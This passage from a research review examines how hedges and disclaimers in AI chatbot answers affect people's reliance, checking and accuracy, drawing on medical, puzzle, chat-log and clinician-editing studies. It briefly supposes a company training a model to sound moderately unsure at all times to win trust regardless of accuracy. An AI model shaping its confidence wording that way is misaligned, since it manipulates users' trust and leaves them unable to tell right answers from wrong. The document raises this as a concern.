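First-person hedges don't always weaken a message. Kim and colleagues based their wording on marketing research by Oba and Berger (2022), who found that "I feel like" persuades people more than "It feels like", and "probably" more than "possibly". "I feel like" presents an opinion rather than admitting a lack of knowledge, as "I'm not sure" does. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person amplifies whatever the speaker conveys, so it could also strengthen an unjustified claim of confidence.

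### When a hedge does more harm than good

Half of the hedged answers in this experiment were right. Most AI systems in use are right more often than that, which matters because hedging a right answer made participants less accurate. In the impersonal group, participants' accuracy on questions the AI got right was 94.8% with plain answers and 83.1% with hedged ones, a drop of 11.7 points. On questions the AI got wrong, hedging raised accuracy by 15.2 points, from 32.8% to 48.0%.

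If p is the share of hedged answers that are right, the average change in accuracy on those answers is:

change = 15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

The gain is zero when p is 15.2 / 26.9, or about 0.57, so the hedge improves accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of hedged answers are right. This threshold is a new calculation from Kim and colleagues' figures, not one they report. By the formula, the hedge raises accuracy by less than two points if half the hedged answers are right, and lowers it by more than six if 80% are.

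The threshold depends on the hedge's wording and the comparison group. For first-person hedges, it is between 69% and 74%, because Kim and colleagues report two figures, 92.2% and 92.9%, for people's accuracy when the AI's answer was right and unhedged. For impersonal hedges, it rises to about 74% if the baseline is the group that never saw a hedge, which accepted fewer of the right answers. These estimates are imprecise because they come from small differences on eight questions.

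The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A patient who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together may suffer far more than one who wrongly avoids a safe combination. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the impersonal threshold rises from 57% to about 80%.

As models improve, hedges have to be better targeted at errors to keep the accuracy of hedged answers below the 57% threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and hedges 15 of its 100 answers. At least seven of the hedged answers would have to be wrong to stay below the threshold. If the model hedged at random, only one or two would be wrong on average.

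Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the reader can do better than the model. In this experiment, people without AI correctly answered 64.7% of the questions the system got wrong, so readers who doubted the system had a real chance of improving on its answers. But according to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores made people more selective about AI advice without improving their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

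### Hedges placed on wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do accompany errors. They used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI worker, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can see the target pattern but not the worker's board. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read these exchanges from the describer's side. After each of the worker's messages, they could accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The worker had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

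Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The table gives the averages, and small differences in the last column are due to rounding.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
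| Description, and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves almost equally often. When a message described the piece precisely, they got better at telling right moves from wrong ones, even without a hedge, because they could compare the description with what the person had asked for.

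The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right moves did not change significantly. These participants told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board. This is the clearest evidence that hedges can help people tell good advice from bad instead of only making them rely on it less, but the researchers had to know already which moves were wrong.

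For a version that a real system could use, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, and added a hedge when it spread its confidence widely across the pieces. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves.

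These hedges lowered acceptance of right moves much more than of wrong ones. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% when a hedge fell on a right move, and from 57% to 41% when it fell on a wrong one. People accepted wrong moves that the system failed to hedge slightly more often, at 62% compared with 56%. None of the overall differences from the version with descriptions alone was statistically significant, so the harm is less certain than the benefit of accurate hedges.

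The break-even threshold is much lower here than for the medical questions. A hedge that loses 38 points on right moves and gains 16 on wrong ones helps only if fewer than about 30% of hedged moves are right. In fact, 13 of the 42 hedged moves (31%) were right, so the hedges did about as much harm as good, even though most of them were on wrong moves. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because a participant who asked for an explanation instead of accepting a right move lost only a little time.

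Participants judged recordings, and their choices did not affect the puzzle. The moves also came from an older model, but Poelitz and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they repeated the uncertainty measurements on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Across the three models, hedging the more uncertain half of placements would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

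### Weaker effects and null results

In other experiments, the evidence that hedges reduce reliance overall is clearer than the evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest, reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between using a model's answer to a trivia question and looking it up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I am sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

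These effects are far larger than the one on the medical questions, where "I'm not sure, but" lowered agreement by a few points. Participants answering the medical questions saw a full answer with linked sources after the hedge and had to give their own answer. In the trivia experiment, one of the two choices was to look the answer up. How much a hedge reduces reliance therefore depends on the reader's other options as well as on the phrase.

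In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people an AI's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, each with an explanation. Participants accepted 91% of answers when the explanation ended without a comment on certainty, 96% when it ended with a confident sentence and 84% when it ended with a hesitant one. The researchers put deliberate errors in some explanations but did not change the answers, which came from a fact-checking dataset, so the hesitant sentence mostly led people to reject right answers. Each person judged only two answers of each type, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

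Nguyen and Do gave university students in Hanoi a four-option question and an AI response that supported a wrong answer. Of the 49 students who saw an assertive response, 35% chose the AI's answer, compared with 40% of the 30 who saw a hesitant one. The hesitant group also chose the right answer less often (30% against 45%). Neither difference was significant. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of hesitant wording on choosing the AI's answer runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 27. That range includes the fall of nearly 15 points that first-person hedges produced on wrong medical answers, so the Hanoi result does not contradict that finding.

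*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is the recent study most similar to the medical experiment, but it replaced hedges with other signals of uncertainty. It gave 192 people eight medical questions of the same kind, again with an AI that was right on half. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step in the AI's reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. The highlighting increased agreement with the AI, while the two kinds of score lowered participants' confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

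Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's real uncertainty estimates, which can show high confidence in wrong answers. Readers may also have assumed that words without highlighting were more reliable than they were. The study shows that adding information about uncertainty can increase reliance, but it does not show that hedges fail, because none of the displays used them.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, studied a science and mathematics tutor that expressed uncertainty in every response. Students adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Like a disclaimer, a hedge on every response doesn't help students tell which ones are wrong. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty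 signal needs to be more credible and that students who stop using the chatbot need help to stay engaged.

### Hedges that make an adviser more persuasive

Hedges can also raise trust. In a 2025 experiment with 156 people, Xu, Song and Lee simulated AI advice in Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. They varied how much uncertainty the advice expressed, using phrases similar to "I'm sure that" and "It could be". Trust, satisfaction and performance were higher with medium uncertainty than with high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

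This does not necessarily conflict with the drop in willingness to use a medical search engine that wrote "I'm not sure". That phrase expresses strong doubt, and the medical experiment did not test an intermediate level. The tasks also differ. A Codenames clue may fit several words, so players have reason to distrust an adviser who is certain, but an adviser who doubts every suggestion gives them little help. Moderate wording may have led players to consider the suggestion without automatically following it, which would explain why both their trust and their performance improved.

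A hedge could make an adviser more persuasive in at least two ways. It could make the hedged claim more convincing, because an adviser who admits doubt seems honest and aware of its limits. Nguyen and Do suggest this as one reason why hesitant wording did not protect their students, though their data cannot confirm it. The hedge could also make the adviser's unhedged claims more credible. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure" about a museum's closing time but not about its address, a visitor may assume that the address is reliable.

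Both of the larger experiments show signs of this contrast effect. In the impersonal group of the medical study, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw only plain answers. In the puzzle study, people accepted more of the wrong moves that the model-based hedges had missed. Both differences are small, and other groups showed the opposite effect. For instance, when only wrong moves were hedged, people also became more suspicious of the wrong moves without hedges. If the contrast effect is real, it is useful when hedges are accurate, because it encourages people to accept answers that are probably right, but it makes unhedged errors more convincing when hedges are badly placed.

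Confident wording can be persuasive too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, with people who were paid to persuade quiz-takers. The models were more persuasive overall, and the human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often. The researchers suggest that people trust a confident, emphatic style, although it may backfire when a quiz-taker knows the answer is wrong. The study did not vary hedging on its own, so it is weaker evidence about hedges than an experiment that changes only the wording.

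People's opinions of hedges don't reliably predict how hedges affect them. Several participants in the study by Sun and colleagues said that statements of uncertainty helped them judge how far to trust the AI. But on average, participants trusted information with a hesitant comment less than information with no comment (3.75 versus 3.97 out of 5), even though the underlying answer was equally good.

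If users trust a moderately unsure AI most, however accurate it is, as the Codenames result suggests, a company could gain trust by training its model to sound moderately unsure all the time. Users might be more satisfied, but the hedges would no longer help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak. Kim and colleagues warn that someone spreading misinformation could add hedges to make it more persuasive.

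Experience could correct such misplaced trust, but only if people find out which answers were right. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary of a study by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), an AI's observed accuracy influenced people's acceptance of its output more than its stated confidence did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjust to an assistant's reliability over several rounds of conversation when they learn the right answers, but not when they don't. Someone who visits a museum that a chatbot said was "probably" open will see whether it is, but someone who asks whether a symptom is harmless may never find out, and so has little chance to learn how far to trust the chatbot's hedges.

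## Whether hedges make people check

Checking a hedged answer is different from disbelieving it. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, but I think the museum closes at 5 p.m." might look at the museum's website, find that it does close at 5, and accept the answer. Someone else might decide that the chatbot is useless and stay at home without checking. People who trust or distrust an answer without checking it may never learn whether it was right.

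Agreement rates don't show whether people checked an answer or only doubted it. When agreement falls after a hedge, as it did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, some readers may have done one and some the other. Unlike people who check well, people who only doubt an answer reject right answers along with wrong ones. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need to know what people did between reading an answer and acting on it, such as what they typed next or which pages they opened.

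### Follow-up questions in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, most of them with ChatGPT. Each exchange consists of an AI answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. A language model classified each response by whether the user asked for support ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"), disputed or corrected the answer, or moved on. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time.

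Biswas and Lin used a list of phrases to find hedged answers, then compared what users did after answers with and without a hedge. They express the difference as a relative risk ratio:

relative risk ratio = (asking ÷ moving on, after hedged answers) ÷ (asking ÷ moving on, after other answers)

Suppose 10 users ask for support for every 100 who move on after answers without a hedge. A ratio of 1.10 means 11 users ask for support for every 100 who move on after hedged answers. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for disputing works the same way. The estimates adjust for the topic, the length of the answer, its position in the conversation and the AI model, among other things.

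| Type of request | Ratio for asking | Ratio for disputing | Change in share asking (points) | Change in share disputing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1.10 | 1.04 | – | – |
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Across all requests, users asked for support slightly more often after hedged answers than after unhedged ones. Disputes also increased, but by even less. The difference between the two increases, measured as ratios, is statistically significant but small. The changes are even smaller in percentage points. For example, after a hedged answer to a request for information, fewer than one extra user in a hundred asked for support.

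The contrast is clearest in technical help, where users asked about hedged answers more often and disputed them less often. The increase in asking narrowly misses statistical significance once Biswas and Lin correct for the number of tests they ran, but the contrast between asking and disputing is well supported. Because disputing fell by more than asking rose, users questioned hedged technical answers slightly less often overall. One possible reason for the contrast is that a user whose computer still doesn't work after a confident instruction says the answer was wrong. If the chatbot had written "this is probably a driver problem", the same user might ask what else it could be.

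These records cannot show that hedges caused the differences. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may ask more follow-up questions about difficult subjects however the answer is worded. Adjusting for topic and length doesn't remove that problem. The phrase list is also imprecise. A person reviewed about 20 of the answers it had flagged as uncertain and found that 72% were. Errors like these usually make an association look weaker than it is.

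A bigger limitation is that the records cover only the chat. Someone who confirms the closing time on the museum's website and then asks about parking counts as moving on, while someone who finds a different time there and reports it counts as disputing. Both have checked the answer, but neither counts as asking for support. People who leave to look something up and never return are missing from the records. Asking "Are you sure?" produces more text from the same chatbot, which is weak verification unless the reply leads to an independent source. Only 1.33% of the answers in the analysis contained a web address, although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

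The wording of an answer was also a weak predictor of what users did next. The type of task and the stage of the conversation predicted their response somewhat better, but still weakly. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users asked about or disputed the answer at least 71% of the time.

### Some people always check and others never do

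In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. A browser extension logged the pages participants visited, which captured checks that don't appear in chat logs. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, and the decision to check depended mostly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the particular answer.

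The study did not test hedges, but it suggests a limit on how much they can increase checking. A hedge can't add checks by people who would check anyway, and it may not influence people who never check. Any effect would have to come from people who check only some of the time.

Participants also rarely followed the source links in the chatbot's answers, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. An experiment that counts only clicks on those links could therefore miss most of people's checking, at least when they can easily use a search engine, as they could here.

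More web searching was not associated with more accurate answers, but consulting another AI source was. The choice of questions may largely explain this result. Yazan and colleagues chose questions with conflicting information online and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the mistake. In the earlier cost example, checking hedged answers was worthwhile only if a check caught more than 60% of errors, and searches on questions like these might not catch that many.

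*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources or read what other people had written. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. These figures probably overstate checking, since people may be more likely to remember the times they were careful.

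Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, several of whom said they would use a confidence rating to decide whether to look further. One said it would show "how much research I should put in myself", which is how an informative hedge should work. Their later experiment with 5,151 people measured opinions of a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people actually look further.

### When a display of uncertainty takes the place of checking

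In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants could open links in the AI's answer or use a search panel beside it, and the software logged both. The three displays of uncertainty had different effects on agreement and checking. The table gives the averages, with a dash replacing any figure whose difference from the first column was not statistically significant.

| Measure | No uncertainty shown | One score per answer | Scores for each step | Word highlighting |
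|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8% | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word highlighting did not significantly reduce checking. It raised agreement with the AI by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so it did not help people tell when it was wrong. Scores for each step reduced checking but left agreement almost unchanged, so an experiment that measured only agreement would have missed the drop in checking.

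Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the step-level display as a form of "internal verification". The display showed a central claim as a box linked to arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. Someone who had weighed those arguments might feel they had already checked the answer. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study described a similar reaction to an AI that sounds confident: "you double-checked, you verified".

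Some of the results support this explanation. The step-level group was the only one to report relying on the AI significantly more than people who saw no uncertainty information. In the final survey, 12 people in this group said they had not verified answers, compared with five of those who saw a single score and four of those who saw highlighting. But their reasons were mostly that they trusted the AI and were satisfied with its answers. One wrote that the tool had summarised all the key information, which concerns the content rather than the scores.

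The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. A single score appeared as a bar, word-level uncertainty as red shading, and step-level uncertainty as a diagram of an argument. No group saw the diagram without scores, so the well-organised argument may have discouraged checking, and the uncertainty scores may have had little effect. The researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the results and had not designed the experiment to test it.

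People in the step-level group searched the web on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Judging by this rough comparison, the display mainly cut searches that would have confirmed a right answer. If people had simply relied on the display instead of checking, they should also have searched less when the AI was wrong.

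Less checking is not necessarily worse. The step-level group made fewer checks than the group without uncertainty information and was about as accurate. Fewer checks could reduce effort, although participants did not finish significantly faster. The other group's extra checks may have achieved little because the questions were hard. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

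Readers can inspect a diagram, whereas a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives them a reason to doubt without helping them resolve that doubt. Hedges may therefore be less likely than diagrams to replace checking, but this experiment did not include hedges, so it cannot show whether they are.

### A small experiment on hedges and citations

Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) ran a more direct test in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. In a laboratory in Seoul, six people answered trivia questions with help from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure". Each answer came with a source that either supported it or was unrelated to it. Participants could click a button to open the source but could not search elsewhere.

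Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened the source, they adopted 58% of the answers that matched it and 16% of those that did not. The hedges therefore seemed to prompt participants to check, and what they found seemed to guide whether they adopted the answer.

Hedging had a much smaller effect on which answers people finally accepted. It reduced acceptance of answers with matching sources from 63.3% to 56.7%, and of answers with unrelated sources from 60% to 50%. With 60 answers in each group, these are falls of four and six answers. Sohn and colleagues interpret the larger fall for answers with unrelated sources as evidence that hedges work selectively, but the two falls differ by only two answers.

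The published averages also imply that participants adopted about 99% of the answers with an unrelated source they had not opened, compared with about 62% of those with a matching source they had not opened. This is odd because someone who has not opened a source should have little idea whether it matches, and any clue that it didn't should have made them less willing to adopt the answer. The error may lie in the averages or in how the researchers calculated them. Either way, the result needs to be repeated in a larger study before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

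Opening a source is also only a partial check, because an answer can be right even if its citation is unrelated. Half of the chatbot's answers in this experiment were correct, but the researchers do not report separately how often participants adopted the right and wrong ones. The hedge may have led people to reject badly sourced answers without becoming any more accurate.

### How common disclaimers still are

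Major chatbots now normally show a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes" in their interfaces. Disclaimers inside answers are less predictable, and most research on them concerns medicine.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo may not represent chatbots of the time, but the average also fell from 12.4% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2024.

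Other studies found disclaimers much more often. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) used a similar definition and found them in 58% of answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 10% from GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues had found them in only 2.1% of answers from the same Gemini model. The questions may explain much of the gap, since Burns and colleagues used messages that patients had written to doctors about their own cases, while Sharma and colleagues used popular search queries.

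How often models include disclaimers also varies with the kind of input, but not consistently. In *A Systematic Analysis*, GPT-4o included disclaimers with no more than about 2% of its readings of medical images by late 2024. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, which used hip X-rays, GPT-4o included them in 96.9% of answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in all of its text answers and none of its image answers, although it answered only five image questions.

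Advice to see a doctor is far more common than a statement that the model is not a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models directed the patient to a medical professional. The advice was firmer when the symptoms were more urgent. Sharma and colleagues excluded such referrals from their count, so the two results are compatible. A referral helps a patient decide how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't help them judge whether the rest of the answer is right.

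### Whether people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Researchers were studying it in computer security before chatbots became common, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Anderson and colleagues on how the brain habituates to security warnings. It would be unsurprising if people also habituated to AI disclaimers, but there is very little direct evidence.

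Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of "banner blindness", or overlooking a notice because it looks like a routine part of the page. The 52 people surveyed read short passages of advice that had a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain text, or at the end in bold, or had no disclaimer. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. For passages about AI, the average rating was 3.11 with a disclaimer at the top and 3.12 with none.

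A more likely explanation is that the ratings did not measure influence. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence above 3 out of 5. Across all the passages, the disclaimer's position made no significant difference. A test of habituation would also have to vary how often people had seen the warning before, and Todkar did not do this. Such a test could show the same people a disclaimer over several weeks and measure whether they noticed it less and checked fewer answers.

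Disclaimers can fail even when people notice them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 people wrote about their political opinions and then received an AI version of their paragraph. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning about AI writing before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose which version they preferred. Without a warning, people edited the AI text 23.1% of the time. No version of the warning reliably changed that rate, even when it described distortions that writers were likely to dislike. However, editing a paragraph about one's own views isn't the same as checking a fact.

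A warning may also repeat what the reader already knows. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of AI users said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. Many participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, including some who saw no uncertainty information, said they checked answers because they knew AI could be wrong. The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives these people no new reason to check.

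Disclaimers seem to have an effect in some settings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), fewer people fully adopted an AI's numerical estimate when they saw a disclaimer about relying on it. Highlighting uncertain text had a similar effect. In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found higher ratios for disclaimers (1.47 for asking for support and 1.67 for disputing) than for hedges. But their disclaimer category includes both stock warnings and cautions about the limits of a particular answer, and models may add such cautions when a question is difficult or contentious. The ratio is also higher for disputing than for asking, so these figures are weak evidence that disclaimers encourage checking specifically.

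### A system that hedges every answer

Suppose that, to be safe, a developer puts "I'm not sure, but" before everything a chatbot writes. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a hedged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as before. The hedge is now just a disclaimer, which a reader can respond to by ignoring it, checking every answer or rejecting every answer, but the reader could have done any of these without it.

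In the earlier example, a 20% risk of error was too low to justify checking, so a reader who responded to the hedges by checking every answer would do worse than one who ignored them. Constant doubt can make people more cautious, as it did with the tutor studied by Li and colleagues, but here that would help only a reader who had badly overestimated the chatbot. If the chatbot were wrong 40% of the time and a reader thought it was wrong 10% of the time, a warning on every answer might persuade them to check and reduce their loss from 4.0 units to 3.0. Stating the error rate clearly once could have the same effect.

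Real disclaimers can be almost useless for identifying potentially harmful answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared how often answers about ten fictional eye emergencies included a disclaimer with how often they were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, the two were almost uncorrelated, so patients who used its disclaimers to decide which cases needed a second opinion would have done little better than chance.

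A system can run into this problem without hedging everything. Biswas and Lin's phrase list flagged 62% of responses from Grok, xAI's chatbot, as uncertain. Suppose a model hedges 62 of every 100 answers and gets 20 of the 100 wrong. In this example, a check is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 30%, so the hedged answers would have to include at least 19 of the 20 errors. If only 72% of the flagged answers really contained a hedge, as in the small review of the phrase list, the model would be hedging about 45 answers, and those would have to include at least 14 of the errors.

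The 62% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a response counts as hedged if it expresses uncertainty anywhere, and a page of advice can qualify with a single "probably". If that word is attached to the one doubtful claim, the reader has only that claim to check, but if every sentence contains a "may" or a "might", the reader again has to choose between checking everything and checking nothing.

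## How clinicians read, edit and rely on hedged text

Medical notes contain many hedges, such as "possible", "likely" and "cannot rule out". Doctors can often do more with these than lay readers can, because the hedges convey more than the fact that a claim may be wrong.

### What hedges do in medicine

Suppose a doctor writes "chest pain, probably muscular; pulmonary embolism unlikely but not excluded". A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and it can kill. The hedges record what the doctor thought at the time, so a colleague who sees the patient the next day won't mistake a working guess for a diagnosis. They also help the colleague decide what to test next, since a test could still confirm or rule out a clot that is "not excluded". And they protect the doctor legally, because if the patient does have a clot, the note shows that the doctor considered one.

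A hedge helps a doctor choose the next test only if a test can remove the doubt. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* separates uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which calls for more data or a specialist's opinion, from uncertainty due to natural variation, which doctors have to accept and manage. The word "possible" could express either kind. Doctors also have many such phrases to choose from, and *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 that each marked doubt more than ten times in one collection of reports.

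*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. A protective hedge can still be true, but a doctor who adds "cannot rule out" to every note has turned it into a disclaimer. Hedging for protection can also backfire, because a note that says "possible pulmonary embolism" but records neither a test nor a reason for omitting one suggests that the doctor saw the danger and ignored it.

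Patients now read these notes too, since US law has expanded their access through online portals. A colleague may take "not excluded" as a reason to order a test. According to research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, a patient who gets no explanation may see the same doubt as indecision or poor care, although a clear and sympathetic explanation can strengthen trust. Patients may also think "possibly" was chosen to be tactful and raise their estimate of the risk, as many people did in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment.

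### How doctors edit hedges in AI drafts

Many doctors now start their notes from an AI-written draft. Ambient documentation software records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a note, which the doctor edits and signs. The doctor therefore reads the model's hedges and is the last person who can change them.

Zhou and colleagues compared draft and final notes from outpatient care at University of California Health, which began piloting two commercial products in late 2023. They analysed 62,811 pairs of note sections, such as the history or the assessment and plan. Software matched similar sentences in the two versions, identified the words that doctors had replaced, and searched both the original words and their replacements for 536 terms.

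| Hedging in the replaced text | Sections | Share of all sections |
|---|---|---|
| None in the draft, some in the final note | 4,803 | 7.6% |
| Some in the draft, none in the final note | 3,135 | 5.0% |
| Some in both | 1,953 | 3.1% |
| None in either | 52,920 | 84.3% |

Doctors introduced hedging more often than they removed it. Three reviewers had labelled each term as adding doubt, adding certainty or neutral, and by those labels the doctors' edits moved 3,440 sections towards doubt and 2,516 towards certainty. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which doctors made 71 times.

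The pattern held for both products and for primary and specialist care, but not for every specialty. Dermatologists' edits shifted the text furthest towards doubt, while urologists' and endocrinologists' edits shifted it towards certainty on average. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for differences in patients or type of note, so the differences between specialties may reflect those factors more than how the doctors edit.

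### More doubt or just more words

The word list is broad enough to include "or" and "if", which often express no doubt about a diagnosis, as in "return if the pain gets worse". Eight of the ten most common swaps involve one of these two words, and those eight account for 199 of the 290 edits in the top ten.

The doctors' replacements were also longer than the original text, which accounts for most of the increase in hedging terms. Across all sections, the average length rose 43%, from 3.8 to 5.45 words, while the number of hedging terms rose 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381. The rate therefore barely changed, from about 2.9 terms per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. In the sections that contained any hedging, it fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3.

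Length also affects the measure of direction. The list has 386 terms for doubt and only 46 for certainty, so almost any added text is more likely to contain a term for doubt. The measure also misses some softening. "Likely" is labeled as doubt, and if "possibly" is too, replacing "likely" with "possibly" counts as no change, even though that swap is the clearest sign in the data that some doctors found the drafts too confident.

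Doctors also deleted 216,199 whole sentences and wrote 165,939 new ones, which contained 77,981 hedging terms. Zhou and colleagues did not directly compare the new sentences with the deleted ones, so their main result covers only the smaller part of the editing.

In 89.5% of sections, doctors made no hedging-related replacement. They may have approved of the draft's wording or not read it closely. Many sections may have had nothing to hedge, or the doctor may have deleted the problem sentence instead. The final text doesn't show which of these happened. To separate approval from inattention, researchers could put overconfident statements in some drafts about fictional visits and see how often doctors correct them.

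There is some reason to worry about inattention. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. A doctor who has just examined the patient usually has a view before the draft appears, which should reduce this deference. But Zhou and colleagues had no record of the correct diagnoses, so even the doctors' edits could have made the notes more or less accurate.

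### When a citation outweighs doubt

Editing a draft shows what doctors are willing to sign, but not whether they would change a decision on a model's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the choice made by CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice and could then change their own answer.

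Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The average combines answers with and without apparent support, and the results for the two differ greatly. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

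| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

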